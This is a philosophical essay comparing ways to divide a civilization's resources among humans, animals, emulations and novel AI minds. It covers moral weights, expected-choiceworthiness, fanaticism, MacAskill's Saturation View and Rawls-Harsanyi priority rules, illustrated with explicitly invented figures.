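# Guaranteed minimum shares for each kind of mind versus maximizing expected moral weight

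## Dividing resources among different kinds of minds

Moral philosophers have mostly discussed fair division among human beings, who need roughly similar things and have roughly equal claims. A civilization able to use the resources of many galaxies could spend them on biological humans, other animals, emulations (digital minds that reproduce the working of a particular biological brain), or novel AI minds (artificial minds whose design copies no brain). Each of these is a *kind of mind*, a class of minds treated as one claimant, though the boundaries between kinds are open to dispute. Dividing resources among them is difficult because nobody knows how much a member of each kind matters compared with a human, or whether members of some kinds matter at all.

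Even when resources are abundant, energy used to keep humans alive cannot also run digital minds, and if the digital minds would have benefited far more from it, that larger benefit is lost. This tradeoff is not only a problem for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the common proposal of a basic income for everybody. If digital minds multiply quickly and have as strong a claim to the income as humans do, an equal stipend falls below what a human needs to live on. Allocating the money by how much good it does is no better for humans, since the sum that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

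### Moral patients, moral weights and value per unit

A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. On most views a dog is a moral patient and a car is not, because the reasons not to wreck a car come from its owner's interests. Many philosophers tie moral patienthood to consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that this requirement may be too strict. They combine leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of wellbeing, and conclude that some existing AI agents (programs that wrap a language model in a store of memories, goals and plans) may have lives that go well or badly, whether or not they are conscious. Ladak, whose work *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites, similarly concludes that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing. Shiller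 (2026), however, argues in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that current AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarizes the position of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that overlooking a conscious AI would be dangerous but emphasizes the opposite error of spending precious resources on the "welfare" of systems that have none. At galactic scale, that error would fill star systems with machines that aren't conscious.

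*Moral weight* is how much a being's welfare counts compared with a human's. It depends partly on the being's capacity for welfare (how good or bad a life it can have) and partly on its moral status. Shulman and Bostrom report that the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the same interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, should count for more in a being with higher status, and that status rests on psychological capacities. Those capacities could exceed human levels, so a being could in principle have higher status than humans. Kagan's opponents reply that humans have full moral status and that no status is higher. Even if they are right, the problem of dividing resources still arises when some beings have a large capacity for welfare or a low cost of living.

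A weight per individual does not settle where a unit of resources should go, because individuals differ in what it takes to keep them alive and well. To get to a figure per unit, one divides:

value per unit = moral weight of one individual ÷ resources that one individual needs

Both quantities on the right are relative to a human, so the value per unit of humans is 1. (The formula assumes that every individual lives about as well, for its capacities, as the humans do.) Suppose an animal has a hundredth of a human's moral weight and lives on a two-hundredth of a human's resources. Its value per unit is 2, so if such animals are moral patients, a unit spent on them yields twice as much morally weighted welfare as a unit spent on humans. In a digital example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months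 of digital life for one month of human life. If each digital mind has the same moral weight as a human, the value per unit is 120. If each has a hundredth of that weight, the value per unit is 1.2, which is still higher than for humans.

An individual's resource needs are about as hard to estimate as its moral weight. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds the world's computers could run by dividing the available computing power by the needs of one mind. In his moderate scenario for 2045, 0.01% of AI computing power goes to digital minds. If each mind needs as much as the small language model Llama-2 7B, that is enough for about 2.2 billion minds. Shiller also considers basing the needs of one mind on the human brain, using Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching it would take about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second. The same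 computing power would then support only about 3 million minds. Weighting each mind by its moral importance might offset part of this seven-hundredfold difference, since a mind the size of a brain may well count for more than one the size of a small language model, but nobody knows how much more.

Counting individuals is another difficulty. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold the conversations of a hundred different virtual friends. If we count these as a hundred individuals, and give each the weight we would have given to one, we multiply the value per unit by a hundred even though the model and chips are the same.

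### Why digital minds could be super-beneficiaries

A *super-beneficiary* is a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than any human, and Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Software copies quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds can grow as fast as its hardware. Their cost of living is low, because virtual goods are cheap and weather, disease and ageing don't affect them. They could run thousands of times faster than a brain, perhaps millions, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. Their designers could give them a larger share of pleasure by leaving out boredom and tolerance, which weaken most human enjoyments. The designers might also make their pleasures more intense than any a human can feel. Evolution had reason to make pain more intense per second than pleasure,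 since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal helps them as much, but an engineer need not keep that asymmetry. If welfare is a matter of getting what one wants, a mind could have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as for the existence of at least fourteen stars, or (more doubtfully) desires of superhuman strength. If it is a matter of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind could have more of them than a human life has room for. Finally, digital minds could be built at the most efficient size, which is tiny if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and giant if it grows faster. That size is unlikely to be exactly that of the human brain.

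Some of these routes are much more secure than others. The argument from superhumanly strong preferences requires a common scale for comparing different agents' desires, which standard utility theory does not supply. Speed adds less than it appears to, because running a mind twice as fast takes nearly twice the hardware, which could run a second copy instead. Low cost of living matters on almost any view that grants digital minds moral status and takes costs into account, and the argument probably depends mostly on it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that advanced technology could also greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in biological humans, though perhaps at higher cost and with some risk to what people value in their own nature. The fair comparison is therefore with those future humans. They still consider super-beneficiaries fairly likely to be feasible once technology is mature,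 because there are so many separate ways to create them.

### What experts expected in 2025

There is little expert opinion on these matters. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters; the remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities, which already take the prospect of digital minds seriously, and Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards believers.

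The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that somebody will ever create one at 73%. The median estimates for creating one were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants were more confident that a brain simulation could have experiences in principle (88%) than that a machine-learning system could (70%). Yet they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind, and brain simulation only 15%. If they are right, the digital minds with the strongest claim to moral status will probably not be created first.

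For several further questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds' combined welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and a trillion humans within ten. Forecasts varied widely, and even without the participants who answered "never", the mean time to match a trillion humans was close to 500 years.

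One participant calculated that a trillion minds with the computing needs of a human brain would require 10^27 operations per second, and thought this much might well be available when the first digital mind appears. Shiller projects that the world's AI hardware in 2050 will perform between 10^23 and about 3 × 10^27 operations per second, with some 3 × 10^25 in the moderate scenario. Hardware alone would support a trillion such minds only in his most optimistic case. The participant was also counting on better algorithms, which may or may not make up the difference.

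The group was sceptical about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Some doubters thought ten years was too short for the breakthroughs such minds would need. Others saw no commercial reason to build them when many smaller systems would be cheaper and more productive, or suspected that welfare grows less than in proportion to computing power. A few questioned whether "a thousand times a human's capacity" means anything. That doubt also applies to every calculation with moral weights, since all of them compare welfare across kinds of minds.

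These answers are weaker evidence against a high value per unit than they may seem. Participants said little about the published arguments for super-beneficiaries, and Caviola and Saad cannot tell whether they had rejected those arguments or never encountered them. The survey also asked about single minds with vast capacities, whereas Shulman and Bostrom focus on efficiency. A mind with exactly human capacity that lives on a thousandth of a human's resources has 1,000 times a human's value per unit, but it would have added nothing to the 7.5%. The participants doubted there would be such vast minds but expected digital welfare to grow very fast, as one would expect if most of the growth came from copies that each use few resources. Their answers also concern a point a decade after the first digital mind, long before anyone could be dividing up galaxies.

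### A running example

Nobody has measured the value per unit of any digital mind, so a comparison of ways to divide resources has to start from invented figures, as the following example does. A civilization has 100 units of resources to spend on four kinds of mind.

| Kind of mind | Probability of moral status | Value per unit, if moral patients | Expected value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
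| Animals | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Emulations | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| Novel AI minds | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The figure of 50 for an emulation could reflect human moral weight and a fiftieth of a human's resource needs. The figure of 1,000 for a novel AI mind could reflect ten times human weight and a hundredth of human needs, or human weight and a thousandth of the needs. The expected value of 100 for novel AI minds comes from a one-in-ten chance that a unit spent on them yields 1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance that it yields nothing.

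For simplicity, the example assumes that either all members of a kind are moral patients or none are, that a kind's hundredth unit of resources does as much good as its first, and that every life is worth living. The last assumption is not safe for digital minds. A fifth of the participants who answered Caviola and Saad's question about the welfare of early digital minds expected it to be negative on balance.

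We can compare four ways of dividing the resources. *Expected-weight maximization* gives each unit to the kind with the highest expected value per unit. Here, all 100 units go to novel AI minds and the other three kinds get nothing, an outcome known as *crowding out*. *Priority to the worst-off kind* directs resources first to whichever kind would otherwise fare worst, even where they would do more good elsewhere. A *sufficientarian floor* is a minimum level of welfare, and bringing the members of every plausible kind up to it takes precedence over gains to those already above it. A *reserved share* is a fixed fraction of the resources set aside for one kind, regardless of how much the other kinds could have benefited from it.

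## The case for maximizing expected moral weight

In the running example, expected-weight maximization leaves humans, animals and emulations with nothing. The case for it starts from the premise, shared by many of its critics, that a benefit does not become less important because of who receives it. The moral weights already include everything about a being that the rule treats as relevant. So if someone wants to give humans more than their weight justifies, a maximizer will suspect them of counting some human trait twice, or of favouring humans for a reason unrelated to anyone's welfare.

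This importance also doesn't shrink as the number of beings grows. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, endorses Bradley Monton's point that the well-being of one more orphan who could benefit from a decision matters just as much as that of the orphans already in the calculation. The underlying principle, *separability*, is that how much one being's welfare matters doesn't depend on how many others exist or how they fare. It leads naturally to a *linear view*, on which twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value.

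That still leaves the question of what to do about beings that may have no welfare at all. A familiar answer for ordinary factual uncertainty is to weigh how good or bad each result would be by how likely it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jill has to choose between three drugs for a patient. Drug A certainly won't cure the patient completely. One of drugs B and C would, and the other would be fatal, but Jill can't tell which is which. In an important sense, she ought to prescribe A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug.

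*Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) extends this to uncertainty about morality itself. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. To find the expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies each theory's figure by one's credence in the theory (the probability one gives it) and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the option on that theory)

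Baker illustrates this with someone who could tell a small lie to avoid an awkward moment. She has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which rates telling the truth at 10 and lying at −100, and two thirds in utilitarianism, which rates them at 1 and 2. The expected values are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying. She should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right, because lying would be far worse than telling the truth if Kantian ethics is correct and only slightly better if utilitarianism is.

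William MacAskill and Toby Ord are the best-known defenders of the theory. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), they observed that people often treated it as the default view although hardly anyone had argued for it, and then they argued for it. Baker names Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli and Wedgwood as further defenders, and works mainly with the version that MacAskill and Ord later developed with Krister Bykvist. Calculating expected choice-worthiness requires a common scale for the different theories, which in this problem includes a choice of unit for moral weights.

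MacAskill and Ord reject a rival rule called My Favorite Theory, under which one acts on the moral theory one finds most credible. If the four kinds' chances of moral status are independent, the most probable view in the running example (at about 49%) is that humans, animals and emulations are moral patients and novel AI minds aren't. A welfare maximizer who acts on that view alone gives all 100 units to emulations. Humans still get nothing, and the expected value falls from 10,000 to 3,000.

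MEC differs from expected-weight maximization, however. They coincide if every theory under consideration measures value by total morally weighted welfare, and the theories disagree only about who has how much of it. Suppose instead that a civilization has 90% credence in the welfare theory and 10% in a theory on which leaving humanity with nothing is a grave wrong. On the welfare theory, moving one unit from novel AI minds to humans reduces expected morally weighted welfare by 99. MEC therefore recommends the move if the wrong is worse than a loss of 891 on the same scale (0.9 × 99 ÷ 0.1). So a believer in MEC can consistently favour a guarantee. Expected-weight maximization also requires confidence that total welfare is what counts.

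Total welfare matters because resources always have another use. A unit of resources that goes to humans gives them 1 unit of welfare and deprives novel AI minds of an expected 100. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft on population ethics, MacAskill recalls an argument from C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare that we can judge an outcome impartially by imagining that we will live through all of the lives in it. Someone who expected to live all the lives that the 100 units of resources could support would want each unit to go where it adds the most good experience, just as people accept a dull afternoon for the sake of a good year.

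The argument is weaker than it looks because giving the unit to humans may deprive no one. There is a 90% chance that novel AI minds aren't moral patients, in which case nobody loses what humans receive. Even if they are moral patients, the ones who lose may be beings who would never have existed, and people disagree about whether failing to create a happy being harms that being. This won't trouble a maximizer who thinks that more good lives make a better world, but that view is an additional assumption.

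### Why one kind gets everything

On a linear view, moving one unit of resources from a less valuable kind of mind to the kind with the highest expected value per unit raises the total by the difference between the two. Each further unit moved adds the same amount, so the total is highest when the most valuable kind has everything. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest value, where any division among the tied kinds gives the same total.

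In the running example, spending 100 units on novel AI minds has a 10% chance of producing a value of 100,000 and a 90% chance of producing none, so its expected value is 10,000.

Maximizing expected moral weight gives everything to the kind of mind with the highest expected value per unit, however small its lead. If the expected value of emulations were 99 per unit rather than 30, novel AI minds would still receive everything. With emulations at 30, novel AI minds lead as long as their probability of moral status is above 3%, since 3% of 1,000 is 30. Lowering that estimate from 3.1% to 2.9% would therefore move all 100 units to emulations.

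Crowding out would happen even without uncertainty about moral status. If the civilization knew that all four kinds were moral patients, novel AI minds would be worth 1,000 per unit and emulations 50, so the result would be the same.

The same reasoning applies within the kind of mind that the maximizer favors. Some designs will produce more welfare per unit of resources than others, and a maximizer will build only the best one. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that copying takes fewer resources than creating new individuals, since a thousand emulations of one person require only one brain scan, while emulations of a thousand different people require a thousand. An AI instructed to maximize the number of emulated lives might therefore look for the human life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere.

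### What a guarantee costs

If humans, animals and emulations are each guaranteed something, the total falls short of the maximum, and on a linear view the shortfall is easy to work out. Let each kind's share be the fraction of all resources that it receives. The expected value of a division, as a fraction of the maximum, is the sum over kinds of the share times (the kind's expected value per unit ÷ the highest expected value per unit). The shares add up to 1, so subtracting this sum from 1 gives the *value forgone*, the fraction of the maximum expected value that the division gives up:

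value forgone = sum over the other kinds of share × (1 − expected value per unit ÷ highest expected value per unit)

The kind with the highest value drops out of the sum because its bracket is zero. In the running example, the brackets are 0.99 for humans, 0.982 for animals and 0.7 for emulations, which add up to 2.672. Guaranteeing each of these three kinds 1% therefore lowers expected moral weight by 2.672% from its maximum.

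| Division of the 100 units | Expected value | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| All to novel AI minds | 10,000 | 0% |
| 1 each to humans, animals and emulations, 97 to novel AI minds | 9,733 | 2.7% |
| 10 each to humans, animals and emulations, 70 to novel AI minds | 7,328 | 26.7% |
| 25 to each kind | 3,320 | 66.8% |

As long as no expected value is negative, none of the brackets can be greater than 1, so the value forgone can't exceed the total share that goes to the other kinds. Even if novel AI minds were worth a million times as much as in the example, the three 1% guarantees would reduce expected value by less than 3%.

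A maximizer will answer that a small percentage can still be a large loss. The 1% guarantees give up an expected value of 267, whereas giving humans the whole endowment of 100 units would yield only 100. If the endowment is the resources of a thousand galaxies, losing 2.7% means losing what 27 galaxies could have produced in their best use. Someone who would never let billions of people go without good lives for the sake of a symbolic gesture needs to explain why it is acceptable here. A defender of the guarantee can reply that it is more than a symbol to those who depend on it, but on a linear view the calculation already includes their benefit, at 1 per unit.

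### Fanaticism

A 10% chance of moral status is not especially small. But suppose there is a fifth kind of mind with a one-in-a-million chance of moral status and, if it has that status, a value of a billion per unit. Its expected value per unit is 1,000, ten times that of novel AI minds, so it gets everything, and the civilization is 99.9999% certain to achieve nothing. A rule is *fanatical* if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value decide everything. The best-known illustration is Pascal's Mugging, in which a mugger promises an astronomical amount of value in return for a wallet. An expected-value maximizer who gives him any chance of telling the truth seems obliged to hand it over if the promise is big enough.

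Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give a less outlandish example, in which a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are trapped in the left room. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that rates the left room at −1 and the right at −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that rates them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are about −101 for the left and −12 for the right, so the 1% credence in strict duties determines the choice and the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical to the highest degree in their classification.

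MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that expected value theory also faces the problem of fanaticism under uncertainty about ordinary facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker examines the candidate solutions and doubts that they carry over.

Bounded value is the simplest candidate. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, a small enough probability of a great outcome can't outweigh the certainty of a decent one. But MEC counts every moral theory that deserves some credence, including the view that total welfare matters without limit. A maximizer who finds a bounded theory attractive must still count the unbounded one, whose stakes outgrow those of its rivals.

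Risk aversion changes how the chooser treats gambles without changing the moral theories. Lara Buchak's version shrinks the probabilities of good results, in one of her examples by squaring them. Squaring would turn the 10% chance for novel AI minds into 1% and the 60% chance for emulations into 36%, so spending everything on novel AI minds would score 1,000 and spending everything on emulations would score 1,800. This doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough prize can offset any shrinkage that leaves the probability above zero. Shrinking small probabilities to zero has other absurd results, such as making a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as good as a penny for sure.

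The more conventional version converts value into utility, which rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Baker considers a choice between two options. The first scores 10 on a moderate theory and 5 on a fanatical theory, while the second scores 5 on the moderate theory and 1,000,000 on the fanatical one. Even with a credence of only 0.00001 in the fanatical theory, the second option wins under MEC, by about 15 to 10. When Baker applies a function that levels off at 100 to the scores, the first option wins by 9.97 to 5.

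In the running example, this kind of risk aversion leads to some sharing. Suppose utility levels off at 1,000, following Baker's curve (1,000 × tanh(value ÷ 1,000)). Spending all 100 units on novel AI minds then has an expected utility of 100, because there is a 10% chance of a value that can't count for more than 1,000. Spending them all on emulations has an expected utility of 600. Splitting them equally between emulations and animals raises this to about 629 if their chances of moral status are independent, because the animals are a hedge in case emulations feel nothing. Humans get nothing, because animals are a better hedge, with nearly the same probability of moral status as humans and twice the value per unit.

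Baker has two objections to this form of risk aversion. First, it hides large differences in stakes near the ceiling. Someone with 49% credence in a theory on which 100,000 is at stake, and 51% in a rival on which 10,000 is at stake, ought intuitively to follow the first theory. But if both figures are reduced to roughly 100, they will follow the rival. Second, anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be uncertain whether risk aversion is appropriate in moral matters. If they weigh risk-neutral and risk-averse choice against each other by their stakes, the risk-neutral rule will tend to prevail because its figures have no ceiling. Baker leaves open the possibility of stopping the regress by insisting that people should simply follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which it is.

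Ignoring hypotheses that we know to be false may work against the mugger, whose story is preposterous. Baker argues that it fails against high-stakes moral theories, since we don't know, for instance, that an absolute ban on murder is false. Nor can we rule out an amplified form of an ordinary moral theory, with the same verdicts but a thousand times the stakes. The two forms agree about every case, so thinking about cases can't tell us which is right.

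Normalization adjusts the stakes directly, stretching or compressing each theory's figures until they all have the same variance. Theories with equal credence then have equal influence, and none can dominate just because it assigns vast stakes. This is a problem when the stakes really are vast. Baker imagines somebody whose credence is evenly split between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, this person should give much more to charity than to bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

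One can also accept fanaticism, but Baker thinks the consequences are very hard to accept. Studying high-stakes theories would become a top priority, theories with infinite stakes would outweigh all others, and the search for the best of them would lead beyond philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Similarly, a civilization allocating galaxies would search for ever less probable minds with ever larger weights. Baker concludes that MEC is therefore much less plausible than rivals that avoid the problem, such as My Favorite Theory.

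Fanaticism is a serious objection to the general theory, but solving it would not much help the kinds of mind that get little or nothing under maximization. Szabo and colleagues propose a non-fanatical rule that ranks options by their credence-weighted median instead of their mean. In the running example, this rule gives all 100 units to emulations, because that division has a median of 5,000 and no other division has a higher one. The lesser kinds get nothing because each unit does more good elsewhere, even when the probabilities are moderate.

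### The Saturation View

MacAskill's *Saturation View*, published in April 2026 and based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, keeps the aim of maximizing but changes what is maximized. It is meant to avoid a monoculture, a future made up of copies of whichever life produces the most welfare per unit.

Two seemingly innocuous principles imply that a world of exact copies of the best life is better than a world with a huge variety of excellent lives. If every life in the varied world were raised to the level of the best one, nobody would be worse off and most would be better off, so the new world would be better. A world with the same number of lives, all exact copies of that best life, would have as many lives at every level of welfare as the new world. The two would therefore be equally good, and both better than the original. MacAskill finds this hard to believe, and he avoids it by denying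 that levels of welfare are all that matters.

He supports this by analogy with a single, enormously long life. Most of us would rather fill it with a range of wonderful experiences than repeat the single best moment, even if we were guaranteed never to feel bored. If variety is worth having within a life, it may also be worth having across lives. Kent had a similar intuition that creating a universe with a billion emulations of one woman, Alice, none of them aware of the others, would be less good than creating one with a billion different people. He added that near-copies have to count almost like copies, since otherwise an optimizer could satisfy the demand for variety by changing the shade of a single pixel.

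The Saturation View turns this into a formula in several steps. It begins with a landscape of possible types of experience, in which similar types lie close together. An experience adds *intensity* to its own spot, and usually to the spots nearby, in proportion to how good it is. A *saturation function* φ then converts the intensity at each spot into a contribution to value. It rises more and more slowly and approaches a ceiling, so the first experiences in an empty region add a lot, and the same experiences in a crowded region add little. Bad experiences go through the same process separately. The value of a world is

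V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

where s ranges over the landscape, I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience, and C(s) is the most value that is available at s.

MacAskill's toy version has nine types in a square grid and uses φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1). An intensity of 3 in one cell is worth 0.75, while an intensity of 1 in each of three cells is worth 1.5 in total. A monoculture can reach at most six cells, including neighbours it spills into, so its value stays below 6 however many copies there are, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

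Because the total has a ceiling, the view isn't fanatical. A sure outcome of value V(B) is better than any gamble between something wonderful and nothing if the chance of the wonderful thing is less than V(B) divided by the maximum. (MEC still faces Baker's argument when someone also gives some credence to the linear view, which is unbounded.) However, MacAskill favours *soft saturation*, on which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-copies is very large, so extra copies keep most of their value until then. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to get halfway to the ceiling.

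Many readers objected, including the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who pointed out in the comments on Forethought's newsletter that moving from the monoculture to the varied world makes particular people's lives worse and no one's better. MacAskill accepted this description in a follow-up post, also titled *The Saturation View*. He replied that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own must also allow that a world can be better without being better for anyone. Thornley's point is still strong, particularly against a maximizer. The original case for maximizing was that putting a unit to a less valuable use takes more from someone than it gives, and the Saturation View sometimes accepts that loss.

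Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill also posted *The Saturation View*, suspected that the appeal of variety is a mistake. They thought that because we enjoy variety, we assume people in a monoculture would be worse off, even though in the thought experiment they aren't. MacAskill had tried to prevent this mistake by stipulating that nobody is bored. One commenter doubted that we can keep such a stipulation in mind, because nothing in human experience resembles it. MacAskill concedes that people who don't share the intuition that variety matters probably won't be persuaded by his view.

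Saturation also violates separability, because one more deeply happy life adds next to nothing if enough similar lives exist elsewhere, perhaps on planets we will never observe. MacAskill answers that each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, and that value is nearly linear at ordinary scales, so distant aliens and ancient Egyptians seldom make a difference. This answer works well for decisions on Earth, but much less well for a civilization with many galaxies, since saturation is meant to matter at those scales.

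If bad experiences saturate too, then after enough torture of one sort, more of it hardly makes the world worse, although it is just as bad for the victim. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. Exempting suffering from saturation would bring back fanaticism, this time about preventing remote chances of immense suffering.

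The landscape is also open to challenge. To avoid the conclusion that enough barely good experiences could be better than a world of excellent ones, MacAskill has to assume that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of it, which one forum commenter called an ad hoc patch. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly that he fitted the landscape to his own and his collaborators' moral intuitions, with no independent facts to check it against. MacAskill acknowledges this, and thinks it legitimate to choose the structure that best fits our considered judgements. That method is common in ethics, but a civilization could hardly use the landscape to settle how much humans should get if its regions already depend on what its makers think of human experience.

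Even if these objections fail, the view guarantees nothing to any particular kind of mind. The landscape consists of types of experience, which different kinds of mind might share. If novel AI minds can enjoy music, friendship and discovery much as humans do, but with fewer resources, a maximizer will use them to produce the experiences in the human region too.

Suppose, though, that human and AI experiences occupy separate regions with the same ceiling M, and that an amount of welfare x in a region is worth M × x ÷ (x + M). Suppose also that a unit of resources is certain to yield a welfare of 1 in humans and 100 in AI minds. If M is 100, the best division of 100 units gives humans about 83, because the other 17 bring AI minds most of the way to their ceiling. If M is 1,000, humans get about 9. If M is above roughly 1,111, they get nothing, because the resources run out before another unit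 for AI minds becomes worth less than the first unit for humans. Under soft saturation, which MacAskill prefers, it would take even more resources to reach that point.

The ceilings need not be equal either. C(s) can be low for human experiences, and MacAskill suspects that human-like lives are only a small part of what is possible. In his follow-up post, he says that a future full of joyful and very diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all of them were of human origin or inspiration, with no AI or alien-like forms of life.

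## Priority for the worst-off kind

Under the rules considered so far, the value of a unit of resources depends only on how much good it does. Under priority rules, it also depends on how well off the recipient already is. If humans are far worse off than novel AI minds, a small gain for humans may matter more than a much larger gain for the AI minds. On the most extreme version, gains to anyone else matter only once nothing more can help the worst-off.

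### Maximin, leximin and Harsanyi's objection

The extreme version comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people negotiating the basic institutions of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own wealth, social position or talents. He argued that, because any of them might end up in the worst position, they would use *maximin*, which ranks each arrangement by its worst position. This leads to his *difference principle*, by which one set of institutions is better than another if the least advantaged do better under it.

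Under maximin, two arrangements are equally good if the worst-off do equally well in both. Rawls favoured a refinement, *leximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Suppose that all four kinds in the running example are moral patients, but that biological humans can use only 40 of the 100 units, perhaps because few planets suit them. Human welfare then can't rise above 40, and about 21 more units in total bring the other three kinds up to the same level. Under maximin, wasting the remaining 39 units is as good as using them. Under leximin, the civilization uses them to raise animals, emulations and novel AI minds to a welfare of about 115 each.

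Rawls's parties were heads of human families. To apply his reasoning to kinds of mind, one has to imagine choosers who might turn out to be mice or machines, and treat each kind as a single party.

The economist Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin is a bad rule even for humans. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. Because the plane might crash, maximin forbids taking the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi claimed that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximizing expected utility would do about as well.

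The job case applies maximin to one chooser's possible outcomes, and it could be applied similarly to hypotheses about moral weights, with the least favourable one as the worst case. The difference principle instead applies maximin to the worst-off party, and Harsanyi gave separate counterexamples to it. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another, a very expensive treatment would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive many gifted students of higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, however many students lose out and however much they lose.

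Rawls accepted implications of this kind and thought they followed from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. In his view, denying someone a benefit because others would gain more treats that person as a means. Harsanyi answered that using people as means involves using their bodies or abilities, or at a stretch their property, so someone who doesn't receive resources they never owned isn't being used. And if putting one person's great need ahead of another's trivial one did violate the principle, putting the trivial need first would violate it even more. His answer is strong for galaxies that nobody owns, but weaker for the resources that existing humans already live on.

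In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modeling different moral ideals, not really disagreeing about a technical point in decision theory. In his view, Rawls kept probabilities out of the original choice to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between persons, while Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anybody to model an impersonal concern for the sum of utilities. If Moehler is right, the flight to Chicago is little help in deciding how to divide resources, because the New Yorker who takes the risk is also the one who stands to gain. The antibiotic and the expensive treatment remain just as troubling, because they involve trade-offs between different people.

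The objection is stronger when applied to kinds of mind, because they differ so much in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. Suppose that all four kinds are moral patients and have the same total welfare. Moving one unit of resources from humans to novel AI minds would lower human welfare by 1 unit and raise the AI minds' welfare by 1,000. Maximin forbids the move, and would forbid it even if the AI minds gained a billion. Leximin also forbids it, because the other kinds' welfare matters under leximin only when the worst-off kind does equally well either way.

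### Equal resources or equal welfare

A rule that favours the worst-off has to specify what they lack. The organisation Animal Ethics notes that some egalitarians want to equalize happiness and suffering, others resources, and others opportunities for a good life. These aims often coincide among humans, but they can conflict when applied across different kinds of mind.

If the civilization equalizes resources, each kind gets 25 units. If all four are moral patients, humans have a welfare of 25, animals 50, emulations 1,250 and novel AI minds 25,000. To equalize welfare, the civilization must give each kind a share inversely proportional to its value per unit. Humans then get about 65.7 units, animals 32.9, emulations 1.3 and AI minds 0.07, and every kind has a welfare of 65.7. After accounting for the probabilities of moral status, equalizing welfare yields 1.7% of the maximum expected value,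 while equalizing resources yields about a third.

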